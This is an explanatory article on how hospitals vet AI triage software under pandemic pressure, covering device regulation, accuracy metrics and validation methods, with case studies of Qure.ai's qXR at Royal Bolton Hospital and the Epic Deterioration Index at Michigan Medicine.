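# Vetting AI triage tools in a pandemic, when buying is rushed and approved products are put to new uses

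## How triage tools work, what an approval covers and how hospitals normally buy

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A triage tool is software that helps staff decide which patients to see, scan, admit or move first. Hospitals had tried such tools for years before COVID-19, mostly at a slow pace. In 2020 some hospitals adopted them within weeks, and the most readily available tool was often one made for another purpose, such as finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays or predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in ordinary patients. Repurposing means using an approved or installed product for a disease, patient group or decision outside the manufacturer's stated use.

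### The decisions and the software

Hospital staff make four triage decisions repeatedly in an epidemic. A nurse at the front door decides who sees a doctor first. Staff also decide who goes into isolation, often before the laboratory result is back. On the wards, doctors decide who gets an intensive care bed and who can go home. The harm from a mistake differs at each point. A missed infection at the isolation step can expose a whole bay of patients, while a patient who goes home too early may get worse with nobody watching. Both are cases of under-triage, which means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition requires. Giving a patient too high a priority also does harm when beds are short, because somebody else needed the bed.

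The first kind of software that hospitals used for these decisions reads an X-ray or CT scan and returns a score, or a picture with suspicious areas marked. KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine* describes a program that marks signs of pneumonia, which a team at the University of California San Diego had worked on for 18 months. When the pandemic came, the hospital rolled it out in two weeks and ran every chest X-ray through it. Doctors there reported that it influenced their decisions about a third of the time, though the hospital had published no data.

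Risk scores instead use data from the patient record, such as age, vital signs, blood results and earlier visits. Some are simple, like the one at Scripps Health, also in San Diego, where a triage nurse called any patient who scored 7 or higher. Others are built with machine learning. One at Mount Sinai in New York identified patients who might be ready to leave within 72 hours, and staff treated its output as a prompt for discussion.

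Language models, which read and write ordinary text, are the newest type of triage tool. The model reads a nurse's note and assigns an urgency level. It can give different answers for the same note on different runs, and it can write things the manufacturer did not intend.

All three work only from the data they receive. Daniel Cabrera, an emergency physician at the Mayo Clinic, gave the news site Quartz a deliberately exaggerated example. A man walks in with a knife in his chest and complains of stabbing chest pain, and his records show that he smokes and has high cholesterol. Software might infer a heart attack and recommend X-rays. Cabrera called such errors mistakes of context and worried that staff would follow the advice blindly.

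### What a CE mark, a UKCA mark or a 510(k) clearance covers

Much of this software legally counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices in Britain. Its pandemic guidance, *Regulatory status of software (including apps)*, lists software that contributes to diagnosis, monitors patients or supports clinical decisions as likely to qualify. A calculator that draws on the electronic patient record probably qualifies too if staff cannot easily verify the data or the result, but one for the Glasgow Coma Score, which a doctor can add up by hand, probably does not.

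In the European Union a device normally needs a CE mark before it goes on sale. The manufacturer assembles technical documentation, a risk analysis and clinical evidence, and declares that the product meets the legal requirements. Devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Above Class I, an outside organisation, called a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Britain, assesses the manufacturer's evidence. For most Class I products the manufacturer's own declaration is enough, so the mark can mean that nobody outside the company has reviewed the evidence. TORTUS, a language-model product that turns consultations into clinical notes, is a self-declared Class I device, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, the record of a discussion in February 2026. The hard question for that product was when note-taking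 becomes decision support, which would probably move it to a higher class.

Britain introduced the UKCA mark after Brexit to replace the CE mark, but has kept accepting both. In October 2026 the government decided to recognise CE marks indefinitely (Law, 2026, *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*). The change still needs legislation and would involve no extra British review before sale (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*). The MHRA wants to keep UKCA as a specialist route for products that are first to market, including AI.

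The usual American route to market is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The two products must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The evidence can come from a test on stored images, without a trial in patients. Clearances can also be narrow. The FDA has a category for software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, and products in it are not cleared to diagnose anyone or to take a scan out of the queue.

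All these routes depend on the product's intended purpose ("intended use" in American law), meaning the use, patients and setting that the manufacturer states and for which the product was approved. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) divides the statement into function, population, user and environment, and calls for evidence on all four. In one invented example, an eye-disease detector is described as being for "patients with diabetes", but its training data came only from people with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 70. The corrected statement specifies trained optometrists, early-stage disease, that age range, that type of diabetes and particular scanners, and gives a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%. Those figures don't show how well the product would work for a teenager with type 1 diabetes.

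In another of the agency's invented cases, a company wants family doctors to use its software to detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. Its data come from specialist radiographers at a single leading centre, using one type of machine, and more than 80% of the patients are women. After review, the company has to study how family doctors manage with the software and narrow the age range, and authorisation comes two years late. The guidance also covers a bundle of risk scores, with one for sepsis and one for cardiac arrest, sold as a single triage package very similar to the products hospitals turned to in 2020. Under the guidance, evidence for some of the scores does not count as evidence for the others.

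A reviewer asks only whether the evidence supports the stated purpose. The hospital has to check for itself whether its scanners resemble those in the study, who will answer an alert at three in the morning and how many flags a day the ward can act on. It also has to judge whether any new use is safe. According to NHS guidance, if the manufacturer rewrites the intended purpose, its approved body (where it has one) must review the change and may have to reassess the file. If a hospital starts using the product differently, that does not trigger a review, and the mark still covers only the old use. Emergency routes, which are legal exceptions for supplying or changing a device in a crisis without the full normal review, alter some of this.

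### Reading the performance figures

Suppose 100 patients arrive with fever and a cough, and 20 of them have the infection the hospital is looking for. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and raises a flag at 60. The threshold is the score at which the tool raises a flag or staff are told to act.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
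| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If a triage tool screens 100 patients, 20 of whom have an infection, it might flag 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, which is 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 16 of 24, or 67%. This is how often a nurse will find that a flag is right, and it falls when the condition becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 100 patients had the infection, the same tool would flag 8 of them and 9 patients without it, so fewer than half of its flags would be right.

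If the threshold is lowered to 40, the tool might flag 19 of the 20 infected patients but also 24 of the 80 uninfected ones, leaving staff with 43 people to isolate instead of 24. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many side rooms the hospital has, which the manufacturer cannot know.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up a tool's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean the infected patient had the higher score in 1,440 of them, with each tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like AUROC because it does not depend on the choice of threshold, but it does not show how well the tool performs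 at the one threshold a ward will use.

Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a flag set at 60 would never go off. Calibration is worth checking early in a repurposed tool, because a new disease can make the old threshold useless even if the ranking stays roughly right.

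### Validation, and what "emergent behaviour" means

Developers start with internal validation, in which they test the model on patients who were held back from training but come from the same hospitals. External validation uses patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Local validation tests the tool on the buying hospital's own patients before staff rely on it. A product can pass the first two and fail the third because the hospital's scanners, laboratory or patients differ from those in the earlier tests.

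The quickest way for a hospital to validate a tool locally is to run it on stored scans or records and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. In silent running, which takes longer, the tool scores current patients, but the hospital hides the scores from staff and later compares them with outcomes. This can reveal faults that stored data may hide, such as a blood result that reaches the software six hours late. Neither method shows whether patients do better when doctors see the alerts. To find that out, a hospital needs a comparison like the one NYU Langone Health in New York planned in 2020, which would randomly split patients into a group whose doctors received the alerts and a group whose doctors did not. KFF Health News reported that it was expected to take four to six weeks.

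The number of infected patients limits how precisely a hospital can measure a tool's accuracy. If a tool catches 16 of 20 infected patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 58% and 92% (a 95% confidence interval). If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. A hospital has too few cases for a precise test before a wave arrives, and no time to run one if it waits for more. Stanford Health Care, for example, did not use AI to manage its COVID-19 inpatients in 2020. Its head of clinical AI integration said that the expected surge, which would have supplied the data for testing, had not come.

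"Emergent behaviour" here means behaviour that earlier checks did not show because it appears only with new patients, new settings or new uses. It can appear even if the software has not changed, and the term does not imply that the software has acquired aims of its own. Much of it is caused by dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or data that makes a model behave differently from when its developers built it, or by shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a signal that correlates with the answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Language models add a further source because they can do many things that nobody has validated. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted technical guardrails against unvalidated uses and thought that disclaimers alone gave too little protection.

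### Buying, in ordinary times and in a surge

Hospitals differ in how they buy, but a careful purchase runs roughly in this order.

| Step | What the hospital settles | What a surge tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical need | Which decision goes wrong now, and whether software would help | The need looks obvious, so nobody defines it |
| Evidence | Whether the intended purpose and the test results fit the planned use | For a new disease there is little to read |
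| Clinical safety | What could go wrong, and who is responsible for each hazard | The clinicians who do this work are on the wards |
| Data protection | Which patient data leave the building, and on what legal basis | Can go faster if lawyers put it first |
| Integration | Links to the image archive or the patient record | Hard to hurry unless the links already exist |
| Contract | Price, liability, updates, how to leave | Short terms or free trials replace a tender |
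| Trial | Local validation, silent running, then limited live use | Easiest to skip |
| Monitoring | Who watches the flags, the misses and the software updates | Starts late |

Diagnostic Robotics, an Israeli company that sells triage software, told Quartz that a deal with a major hospital might normally take six months, but that it closed more than 40 contracts in three weeks of March and April 2020. The figures are the company's own, but it is believable that buying sped up. Buyers had a good reason, since sorting patients before they arrived kept infectious people away from staff. The Mayo Clinic, by contrast, had spent three years on its own emergency-room algorithm and was still working on it.

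The influenza wave of autumn 2026 shows how little warning a hospital may get, even with a familiar disease. In England, weekly hospital admissions for flu rose from 5.03 to 8.98 per 100,000 people between one week in mid-November and the next, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Latest weekly winter virus surveillance data* (2026). A week later the rate was 12.6, already above the previous winter's peak (Pagel, 2026, *Shaping up for a bad flu year in England*). *Thousands fill hospital beds as early flu wave sweeps England* (Kirby and Jones, 2026) reported that flu patients filled an average of 3,834 beds a day, against 1,717 in the same week of 2025. Pagel is wary of the "record" headlines because the records go back only to 2021 and an early season fills beds sooner. New admissions were about 1.5 times the previous year's, a smaller increase than in occupied beds.

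Nobody could say how long admissions would keep growing. Growth had slowed from 80% to 40% a week. In the previous winter, admissions peaked one week after such a slowdown, but in other years they grew for three more weeks. Forecasts for the United States were no more precise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 new flu admissions for the week ending December 12, while rating the season's severity so far as low. A manager choosing a tool that takes a month to connect would not have known whether it would be ready before the peak.

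The wave would also have changed how often the tool's flags were correct. The share of English laboratory samples testing positive for flu rose from 11.5% to 23.8% in about two weeks, according to the first bulletin and UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026). If the same shares of the patients a hospital scored had flu, the proportion of correct flags from the imaginary tool in the table would have risen from 51% to 71%, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged. That proportion would fall again as the wave subsided. Testing the tool during one week of a surge therefore gives its positive predictive value for that week only.

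All this makes a hospital more likely to choose the product already on its network. The contract exists, the data links work and the data-protection file needs only an amendment. For a new disease, though, the hospital must again review the evidence, assess clinical safety and run a trial.

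## A tuberculosis X-ray reader used for COVID-19 at Royal Bolton Hospital

Royal Bolton Hospital, in Greater Manchester, had chosen an AI chest X-ray reader and planned a slow, careful trial of it before COVID-19 reached Britain. In April 2020 the hospital began using a modified version for a different disease, COVID-19, and in a different role. Most details of the case come from the radiologist who led the project and the company that made the software, and both wanted it to succeed.

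### From second opinion to first reading

Patients at Bolton often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their X-rays. Rizwan Malik, the lead radiologist, thought software could give emergency doctors a provisional reading sooner. In September 2019 he designed a six-month trial of qXR, made by the Mumbai company Qure.ai, to provide a second reading of every chest X-ray his trainees handled. If its readings consistently matched his own, he would keep it permanently as a check on the trainees' work. Hospital and NHS committees took four months to approve the plan, according to AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage covid-19 patients* (2020), which reprints the opening of an article by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review*.

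The plan included local validation. A senior radiologist would read the same X-rays as the software, so the hospital would learn how often qXR was wrong on Bolton's patients. During this period, a mistake by the software could do little harm.

When the pandemic came, many NHS doctors were isolating at home, and some laboratory tests took more than 24 hours. Malik remembers watching a television report in February 2020 about Italian doctors choosing who would get a ventilator bed, and wondering whether AI could help. Qure.ai adapted qXR within weeks, and Malik's new proposal had it give the first reading. When the BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19* appeared, the software had been running on every chest X-ray at the hospital for about a week. Malik estimated that it had scored more than 100 patients. Health Innovation Manchester's *Royal Bolton Hospital joins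 forces with Qure.ai to use AI* reports that the hospital performs more than 45,000 chest X-rays a year, or over 800 a week. Malik's figure is low by comparison, so either X-ray numbers had fallen sharply or his estimate was very cautious.

The new use went from idea to live service in less than three months, whereas committee approval for the more modest plan had taken four. Malik credited the speed to a digital innovation board that the trust had set up before the pandemic, according to *Artificial intelligence in the real world*, Building Better Healthcare's account of a talk he gave at the end of 2020. He said that without the board he would only just have been getting sign-off. The medical director, who sat on the board, told the finance director that "you can have no hospital, or you can have this mitigation", and the finance department agreed to the cost.

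Malik also told the BBC that the system had gone through standard checks and procurement. The two accounts are compatible if most of the checks were done for the original plan. In that case, the committees had examined a general X-ray reader that would double-check trainees, and their approval was little evidence about a COVID-19 score for emergency doctors.

Malik's dates are not quite consistent. In the talk he said he read about Qure.ai on that day in February, five months after he had supposedly designed a trial of its product. The September date is probably right, because it comes from an article published in April 2020, when the events were recent. February is more likely to be when he thought of using the product for COVID-19.

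Malik had also done consultancy work for Qure.ai, he told the BBC. A profile by HIMSS, a health technology association, describes him as managing director of a consultancy that advises both the NHS and vendors. A radiologist who already knows a company and its product is valuable to a hospital in a hurry. But Malik had found the product and proposed both uses of it, and under the original plan its results would have been judged against his readings. A colleague with no link to the company would have been a better judge of its accuracy.

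### What the CE mark covered and what changed

Qure.ai announced the CE mark for qXR in May 2018. According to the company's press release, *Qure.ai’s qXR Becomes First AI-based Chest X-ray Interpretation Tool* (2018), the product detected 15 common abnormalities and marked them on the image for a clinician to confirm. The release mentioned tuberculosis screening in places without trained staff as one existing use. Later accounts were narrower. The write-up of Malik's talk described the product as certified "for TB", while Koh, in *Bolton NHS partners with Qure.ai for monitoring of COVID-19 patients*, wrote of tuberculosis "and other abnormalities". The press release's broader description is more likely to be right, and it makes Bolton's use of qXR easier to justify. COVID-19 pneumonia shows up on an X-ray as opacities (hazy patches) and consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or tissue),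 and qXR already looked for such signs.

COVID-19 was still new, and bacterial pneumonia and other viruses can produce the same patches, so a radiologist might agree with every mark the software drew and still not know which infection the patient had. Claiming that a patient probably has COVID-19 requires different evidence from claiming that there is consolidation in both lungs. CAD4COVID, which Thirona and Delft Imaging launched in the same months to support specialists managing COVID-19 cases, was also adapted from a tuberculosis reader. A good record in tuberculosis could not show how well either product distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonias.

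Qure.ai had also changed the model. Press reports gave confused accounts of the change, and the clearest description is the company's own, in *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19*. The company had trained the underlying reader on 2.5 million chest X-rays. For COVID-19, it added a step that combined the reader's existing findings into a single score called Covid-19 Risk. Opacities and consolidation raised the score if they lay in both lungs and towards the outer edges. Other findings, including a cavity, a distinct nodule and fluid around the lungs, lowered it. Qure.ai tuned this step on X-rays from 300 people with COVID-19 and 300 without, collected in India and Europe.

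It then tested the result on a separate set of 11,479 X-rays, of which 515 came from patients with a positive PCR test (the standard laboratory test for the virus). News reports described these "11,000 further images" as training data. The BBC first wrote that the software had trained on more than 11,000 X-rays, including around 500 confirmed COVID-19 cases. About eight hours later it changed the total to 2.5 million but kept the figure of 500 cases. The write-up of Malik's talk gives 25 million, almost certainly a slipped decimal point, since a later Qure.ai product page, *qXR*, puts the training set at only 9 million. The company had followed better practice than the reports implied, because it kept its test images separate from those it used for tuning. But the COVID-19 score was based on 300 cases, and a buyer who relied on the press would have thought there were more.

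This was a small addition to established software, but it produced a new output with a new threshold, and it could go wrong in new ways. For example, heart failure often causes fluid around the lungs, which could lower the score of an older patient who also had COVID-19. According to Omnia Health, the COVID-19 release was version 2.1, with version 3 due soon after. The manufacturer normally required an update to do better on 15 or 16 datasets, each from a different country, and had to go back to the regulator for every major change. A hospital in Bolton's position should ask the manufacturer to state in writing whether the version on offer counts as a major change.

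The third change was in the software's role, which accounts describe differently. In *The impact of AI at The Royal Bolton NHS Hospital, UK* (2022), Qure.ai described qXR as "a second read to ensure no potential cases were missed". But according to the same account, doctors also used it to sort patients into high, medium and low priority while they waited more than a day for PCR results, and it supported clinicians out of hours, including those with less experience of reading chest X-rays. In 2020 Malik told the BBC that it would help clinicians decide "which patients they'll admit, which they'll send home". Radiologists still wrote the official report, and the treating doctors remained responsible for the diagnosis.

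Both descriptions can be accurate. Officially, the radiologist's report was the reading that counted and the software was an extra. But at triage, a junior doctor working at night had qXR's score before any specialist had seen the image, and the decision to admit or discharge often could not wait for the report. Thomas Daniels, a respiratory specialist in Southampton, told the BBC that a radiologist's report can take hours or sometimes days.

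That makes false negatives harder to catch. Malik pointed out that doctors could override a false positive, and a flag does make them look at the patient again. But a low score gives a tired doctor no reason for a second look, and the radiologist's correction may come after the patient has gone home. Under the 2019 plan, Malik would have been reading the same X-rays himself.

By November 2023, the stated purpose of qXR included supporting doctors outside radiology. The Royal College of Radiologists' product listing, *qXR*, describes a Class IIb device that supports radiologists "or other licensed medical practitioner". That wording would cover an emergency doctor, but it applies to a later version of the product and does not show what the 2018 mark covered.

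### The dispute with the regulator

Qure.ai, with the trust's support, asked the MHRA for a derogation, a British emergency authorisation, to use qXR for one specific COVID-19 purpose. By Malik's account, the MHRA refused and "told us to shut down", although he considered the product's existing CE certification appropriate. He said the team challenged the decision, asked for clarification and won, but he gave no dates and did not say what the agency had conceded. Building Better Healthcare was reporting a talk to the advisory board of Highland Marketing, whose judges had just given the project an award, so the audience had little reason to argue the regulator's side.

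In May 2021 somebody asked the MHRA for all documents on Qure.ai's COVID-19 technology, including the evidence it had considered and its discussions with the company and the trust. The agency refused. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on documents relating to Qure.ai's COVID-19 technology* (2021) explains that the law forbids a public authority to release what it learns about a business through its regulatory work. A refusal to grant an exemption would not appear in MHRA's *Medical devices given exceptional use authorisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* either, because it lists only the products that received one.

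MHRA's *Exemptions from Devices regulations during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* told manufacturers that the agency did not expect a derogation request for a CE-marked device if its intended use had changed only a little, such as from ordinary wards to intensive care. In such cases the manufacturer should carry out a risk assessment and ask its notified body for advice. The MHRA may have turned the application down because it thought a CE-marked product did not need a derogation, and the order to shut down may have been a misunderstanding. Or it may have first considered COVID-19 a significant change, then accepted that doctors would be using findings the mark already covered. Both explanations fit Malik's account.

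Later guidance was less favourable to Bolton's position. The December 2021 version of MHRA's *Advice for manufacturers* required adequate clinical evidence from any manufacturer that wanted to add COVID-19 as a new indication. If the intended purpose had changed significantly, the manufacturer could apply for an exceptional use authorisation or run a fast-tracked clinical study. The Covid-19 Risk score made a claim about the patient that qXR had not made before, whereas moving a monitor from a ward to intensive care only changes where people use it. I expect most reviewers would call the score a new indication.

 

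Even by Malik's account, the trust won only permission to keep using the software. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the MHRA said it does not itself assess devices for marking and has no say in what the health service buys. The MHRA's change of mind was therefore not evidence that qXR could detect COVID-19.

### The innovation board and its questions

The trust had set up its digital innovation board because companies kept approaching it. The board included the chief information officer, the medical director and a couple of radiologists. It found hundreds of suppliers, but few had a CE mark and fewer still had certification for diagnosis. Many companies wanted the trust to find a use for their product, and many promised savings on radiologists, even though they were pitching to radiologists. Companies also became defensive when the board asked where their data came from and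 who would be responsible if something went wrong. In response, the board wrote a set of questions.

| The board's question | The answer for qXR in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Where do the data come from, and do they suit the patients here? | Qure.ai tuned the COVID-19 score on X-rays from India and Europe, and Malik judged the data applicable |
| Who owns the data, who profits, and are sharing agreements in place? | Malik gave no details in his talk |
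| How secure are the data, and what happens to them in a cloud product? | The hospital had the company install a server behind its own firewall |
| Does the product have approval, and is the approval relevant to this use? | It had a CE mark, but the MHRA at first objected to the COVID-19 use |
| Why do it, if nobody has done it before? | Test results were slow, and Italy had shown what might be coming |

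The firewall was the board's most concrete success. Qure.ai normally offered qXR as a web service that a hospital could connect to within minutes. At Bolton, the patient data stayed on the hospital's network, and the company could see the system only with time-limited permission from the IT department. This also makes it harder for a vendor to change the software without the hospital noticing, which is useful when new versions arrive quickly.

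However, the list doesn't include a question about how accurate the product is on the hospital's own patients. Bolton could have got part of the answer in a day or two by running qXR on 400 of its emergency X-rays from the winter of 2018–19. None of those patients had COVID-19, so every flag would have been a false positive, and the test would have measured qXR's specificity at Bolton to within about four percentage points. Malik doesn't mention such a test in his account. He also didn't name any emergency or ward doctors among the board's members, although they were the people who would act on the score at night.

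### What 91% and 77% would mean on a ward

Qure.ai measured a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 77.5% on its own test set. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity to score 2,000 patients, once at the height of a wave and once when the virus is scarce.

| | 40% infected | 5% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 800 | 100 |
| Infected and flagged | 728 | 91 |
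| Uninfected but flagged | 276 | 437 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 17% |
| Infected but not flagged | 72 | 9 |
| Share of unflagged patients who are infected | 7% | 0.6% |

At the height of the wave most flags are right, but putting all flagged patients in shared bays would expose 276 uninfected people to the virus, and 72 infected patients without flags would go to wards meant to be clean. When the virus is scarce, five in six flags are wrong, but a patient without a flag is very unlikely to be infected. A sensible hospital would use the score differently in the two situations. It might isolate flagged patients in single rooms at the height of the wave, and use the score only to decide whose PCR test to hurry when the virus is scarce.

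Qure.ai's test set was close to the second column. Only 4.5% of its X-rays came from infected patients, a share the company chose to match published estimates. At that rate, about 16% of flagged X-rays would have come from infected patients.

The specificity of 77.5% also does not show how well the software handled uninfected people whose X-rays were abnormal for other reasons. Of the 10,964 X-rays from uninfected people, 9,000 were normal and 1,964 showed some abnormality. At that specificity, the software wrongly flagged roughly 2,470 X-rays, at least 500 of them normal. The published figures do not rule out that it flagged every abnormal one. The abnormal X-rays resemble the hard cases in an emergency department, where many patients without COVID-19 have some other lung or heart disease.

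The sensitivity is also open to doubt. Qure.ai counted any X-ray taken while the patient was testing positive, which could include people already very ill in hospital. Some patients arriving at hospital are at an early stage, and in one study 31% of people with COVID-19 had normal X-rays, with no sign of the disease for a radiologist or software to find.

### Tests on COVID-19 patients

The most informative test of the modified qXR ran for eight weeks in April and May 2020 at a private hospital in Mexico City. *Using artificial intelligence to risk stratify COVID-19 patients based on chest X-ray* (Hipolito Canario, Fromke and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on 625 X-rays, qXR agreed with four radiologists 94% of the time about whether there were opacities and 88% of the time about consolidation. qXR did this work well, and it was close to the work covered by its CE mark.

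The software was much worse at predicting who had the virus. For 113 patients, the team could compare the COVID-19 score with a PCR result. The software rated 64.4% of the patients with a positive test as medium or high risk, but gave the same rating to half of those with a negative test. By the team's estimate, 69.9% of medium or high ratings were right, which is not much higher than the share of all these patients who were infected, around two thirds. Among patients without a medium or high rating, only 41.6% were free of the virus.

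The paper's abstract reports much better figures, 89.7% and 80.4% instead of 69.9% and 41.6%. Hipolito Canario and colleagues got them by putting Qure.ai's own sensitivity and specificity into the formula, which gives those results only if about 68% of patients are infected. A manager with ten minutes to read the evidence would probably have seen only the abstract.

The sample was small, and doctors had chosen which patients got both an X-ray and a PCR test. The team attributed the low specificity to this selection, since perhaps only people with worrying symptoms had both. That may well be right, but those are also the people an emergency department has to sort. The team also left out eight patients whom the software had rated as low risk, the group a hospital would most want to know about before sending anyone home. If the Mexican rates held for the 2,000 patients at the height of the wave,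 46% of flags would be right instead of 73%, and 32% of the unflagged patients would be infected instead of 7%.

qXR looks better as a measure of how ill a patient is. *Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes* followed 697 Italian patients who were already known to have COVID-19. A qXR score of 30 or more on the first X-ray independently predicted admission to intensive care or death before admission, according to Francesco De Cobelli of the San Raffaele hospital in Milan, whom Qure.ai quoted in *Qure.ai's tech is as reliable as radiologists for Covid assessment*. A later study, which Applied Radiology's *AI-Enabled Chest X-Ray Solution Shows Promise Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia* summarised, found that qXR agreed consistently with radiologists, particularly when patients were getting worse. Bolton used the software to follow the disease's progress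 too, and these results support that use. They do not help a doctor who has to decide whether a new arrival is infected.

There is very little evidence from Bolton's own patients. Qure.ai's 2022 account of the software's impact there repeats the figures of 91% and 77% from its 2020 test set. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, told the BBC in spring 2020 that hospitals should be free to try new tools quickly, but that randomised trials were needed to show whether they helped. Nobody had presented any evidence, though he said, "It wouldn't be too hard to get evidence at this stage."

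Later projects with qXR went more slowly. *Greater Manchester Chest X-Ray AI Pilot Project* (Bramley, Evison and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that spent six months on preparation before six months of evaluation in clinical use. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes a randomised trial in the NHS. Before the trial began, the researchers trained everyone who reported X-rays, and they kept the software unchanged until it ended. Bolton NHS Foundation Trust later joined six other Greater Manchester trusts in adopting a chest X-ray reader from a different company, Annalise, to look for lung cancer.

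## The Epic Deterioration Index: a score already installed and then used for COVID-19

Many American hospitals started using the Epic Deterioration Index for COVID-19 patients without a supplier to question, a board to persuade or a regulator to argue with, all of which Royal Bolton had, because the software was already running. The index is a risk score that warns when a ward patient may be getting worse, and it is built into Epic's electronic record system, which many large American hospitals use. Hospitals didn't have to buy anything, so they did not go through the checks that come with a purchase. A hospital could start using the score for COVID-19 by telling doctors to look at a number already on the screen.

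Stanford tested the Epic Deterioration Index because it was already integrated with the hospital's records, according to *Stanford tests EHR tool that can predict if COVID-19 patients will need* in Becker's Hospital Review. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was under more pressure. Its best-case forecast in March 2020 was for three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, Reuter reports in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. It prepared a field hospital at an indoor running track for stable patients, but had no way of choosing whom to send there. Two weeks before the planned opening, it decided to use the index. "The short game was that we had to go with the score we had," said Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee that oversees such tools.

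### How the score works and what hospitals knew about it

The index runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means greater risk. Epic's software recalculates it every 15 minutes from the patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments (such as level of consciousness and need for oxygen) and laboratory values, including potassium, sodium and white cell count. The score is meant to predict whether the patient will die or need a rapid response team, resuscitation or intensive care in the next 12 to 38 hours. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes the model as an ordinal logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into probabilities for a ranked set of outcomes. Epic keeps the weights secret.

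According to *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (Ross, 2020), Epic had trained and tested the model on more than 100,000 hospital stays at three health systems between 2012 and 2016, so none of those patients had COVID-19. When hospitals began to rely on the score in spring 2020, no peer-reviewed study had measured its accuracy in patients with or without the disease.

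Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), a press release from April 22, said that hundreds of hospitals used the model and quoted a doctor in Washington state: "This is helping save lives." It also said that Epic had enlisted Stanford and others to validate the model for COVID-19. Four weeks later, Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. The company added that in more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the model had shown a high risk over three hours ahead. More than half of those cases may therefore have had no such warning.

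### A fast local validation, step by step

The University of Michigan team released its first results in April 2020 as a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed. It included patients admitted as late as April 7. Michigan had run the index silently since late 2018, calculating it for every inpatient without using it in any clinical protocol. The team could work so fast because these scores were already on file when the pandemic came.

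The team studied 174 adults with COVID-19 who had entered an ordinary ward from March 9 onwards. It excluded 124 patients who had gone straight to intensive care, because staff could already tell they were ill without a score. It also excluded three patients discharged to a hospice, eight without scores, and 78 who were still in hospital and had not yet got worse.

The team then defined a bad outcome as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death in hospital, whichever came first. Hospitals record the time of all three, so nobody had to read charts and make judgements. The team used only scores from before the outcome, and counted a patient as flagged if the score crossed the threshold even once, because one crossing would set off an alert.

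The team then plotted sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at every possible threshold, and its intensive care doctors helped choose two. The high threshold would mark patients likely to need intensive care, and the low one, applied to the highest score in the first 48 hours, would mark patients who might be safe in the field hospital. The team published its code so that other hospitals could run the same analysis on their own stored scores.

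*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, by Singh, Valley and colleagues, is the fuller version, published in a journal in July 2021.

| | Preprint, April 2020 | Published study, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of admission | March 9 to April 7 | March 9 to May 20 |
| Size | 174 patients | 392 hospitalisations |
| Bad outcomes | 61 (35%) | 103 (26%) |
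| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) |
| High-risk threshold | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| Share who reached it | 17% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 39% | 39% |
| Median warning | 28 hours | 24 hours |
| Low-risk threshold | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Share of low-risk patients who stayed well | 93% | 90% |

The two versions have very similar results, but the second is not an independent check on the first because it includes the same early patients. The team also chose each high-risk threshold using the same patients it then used to measure performance, which tends to make performance look better than it is. Keeping the threshold at 64.8 and applying it only to patients admitted after April 7 would have been a stricter test.

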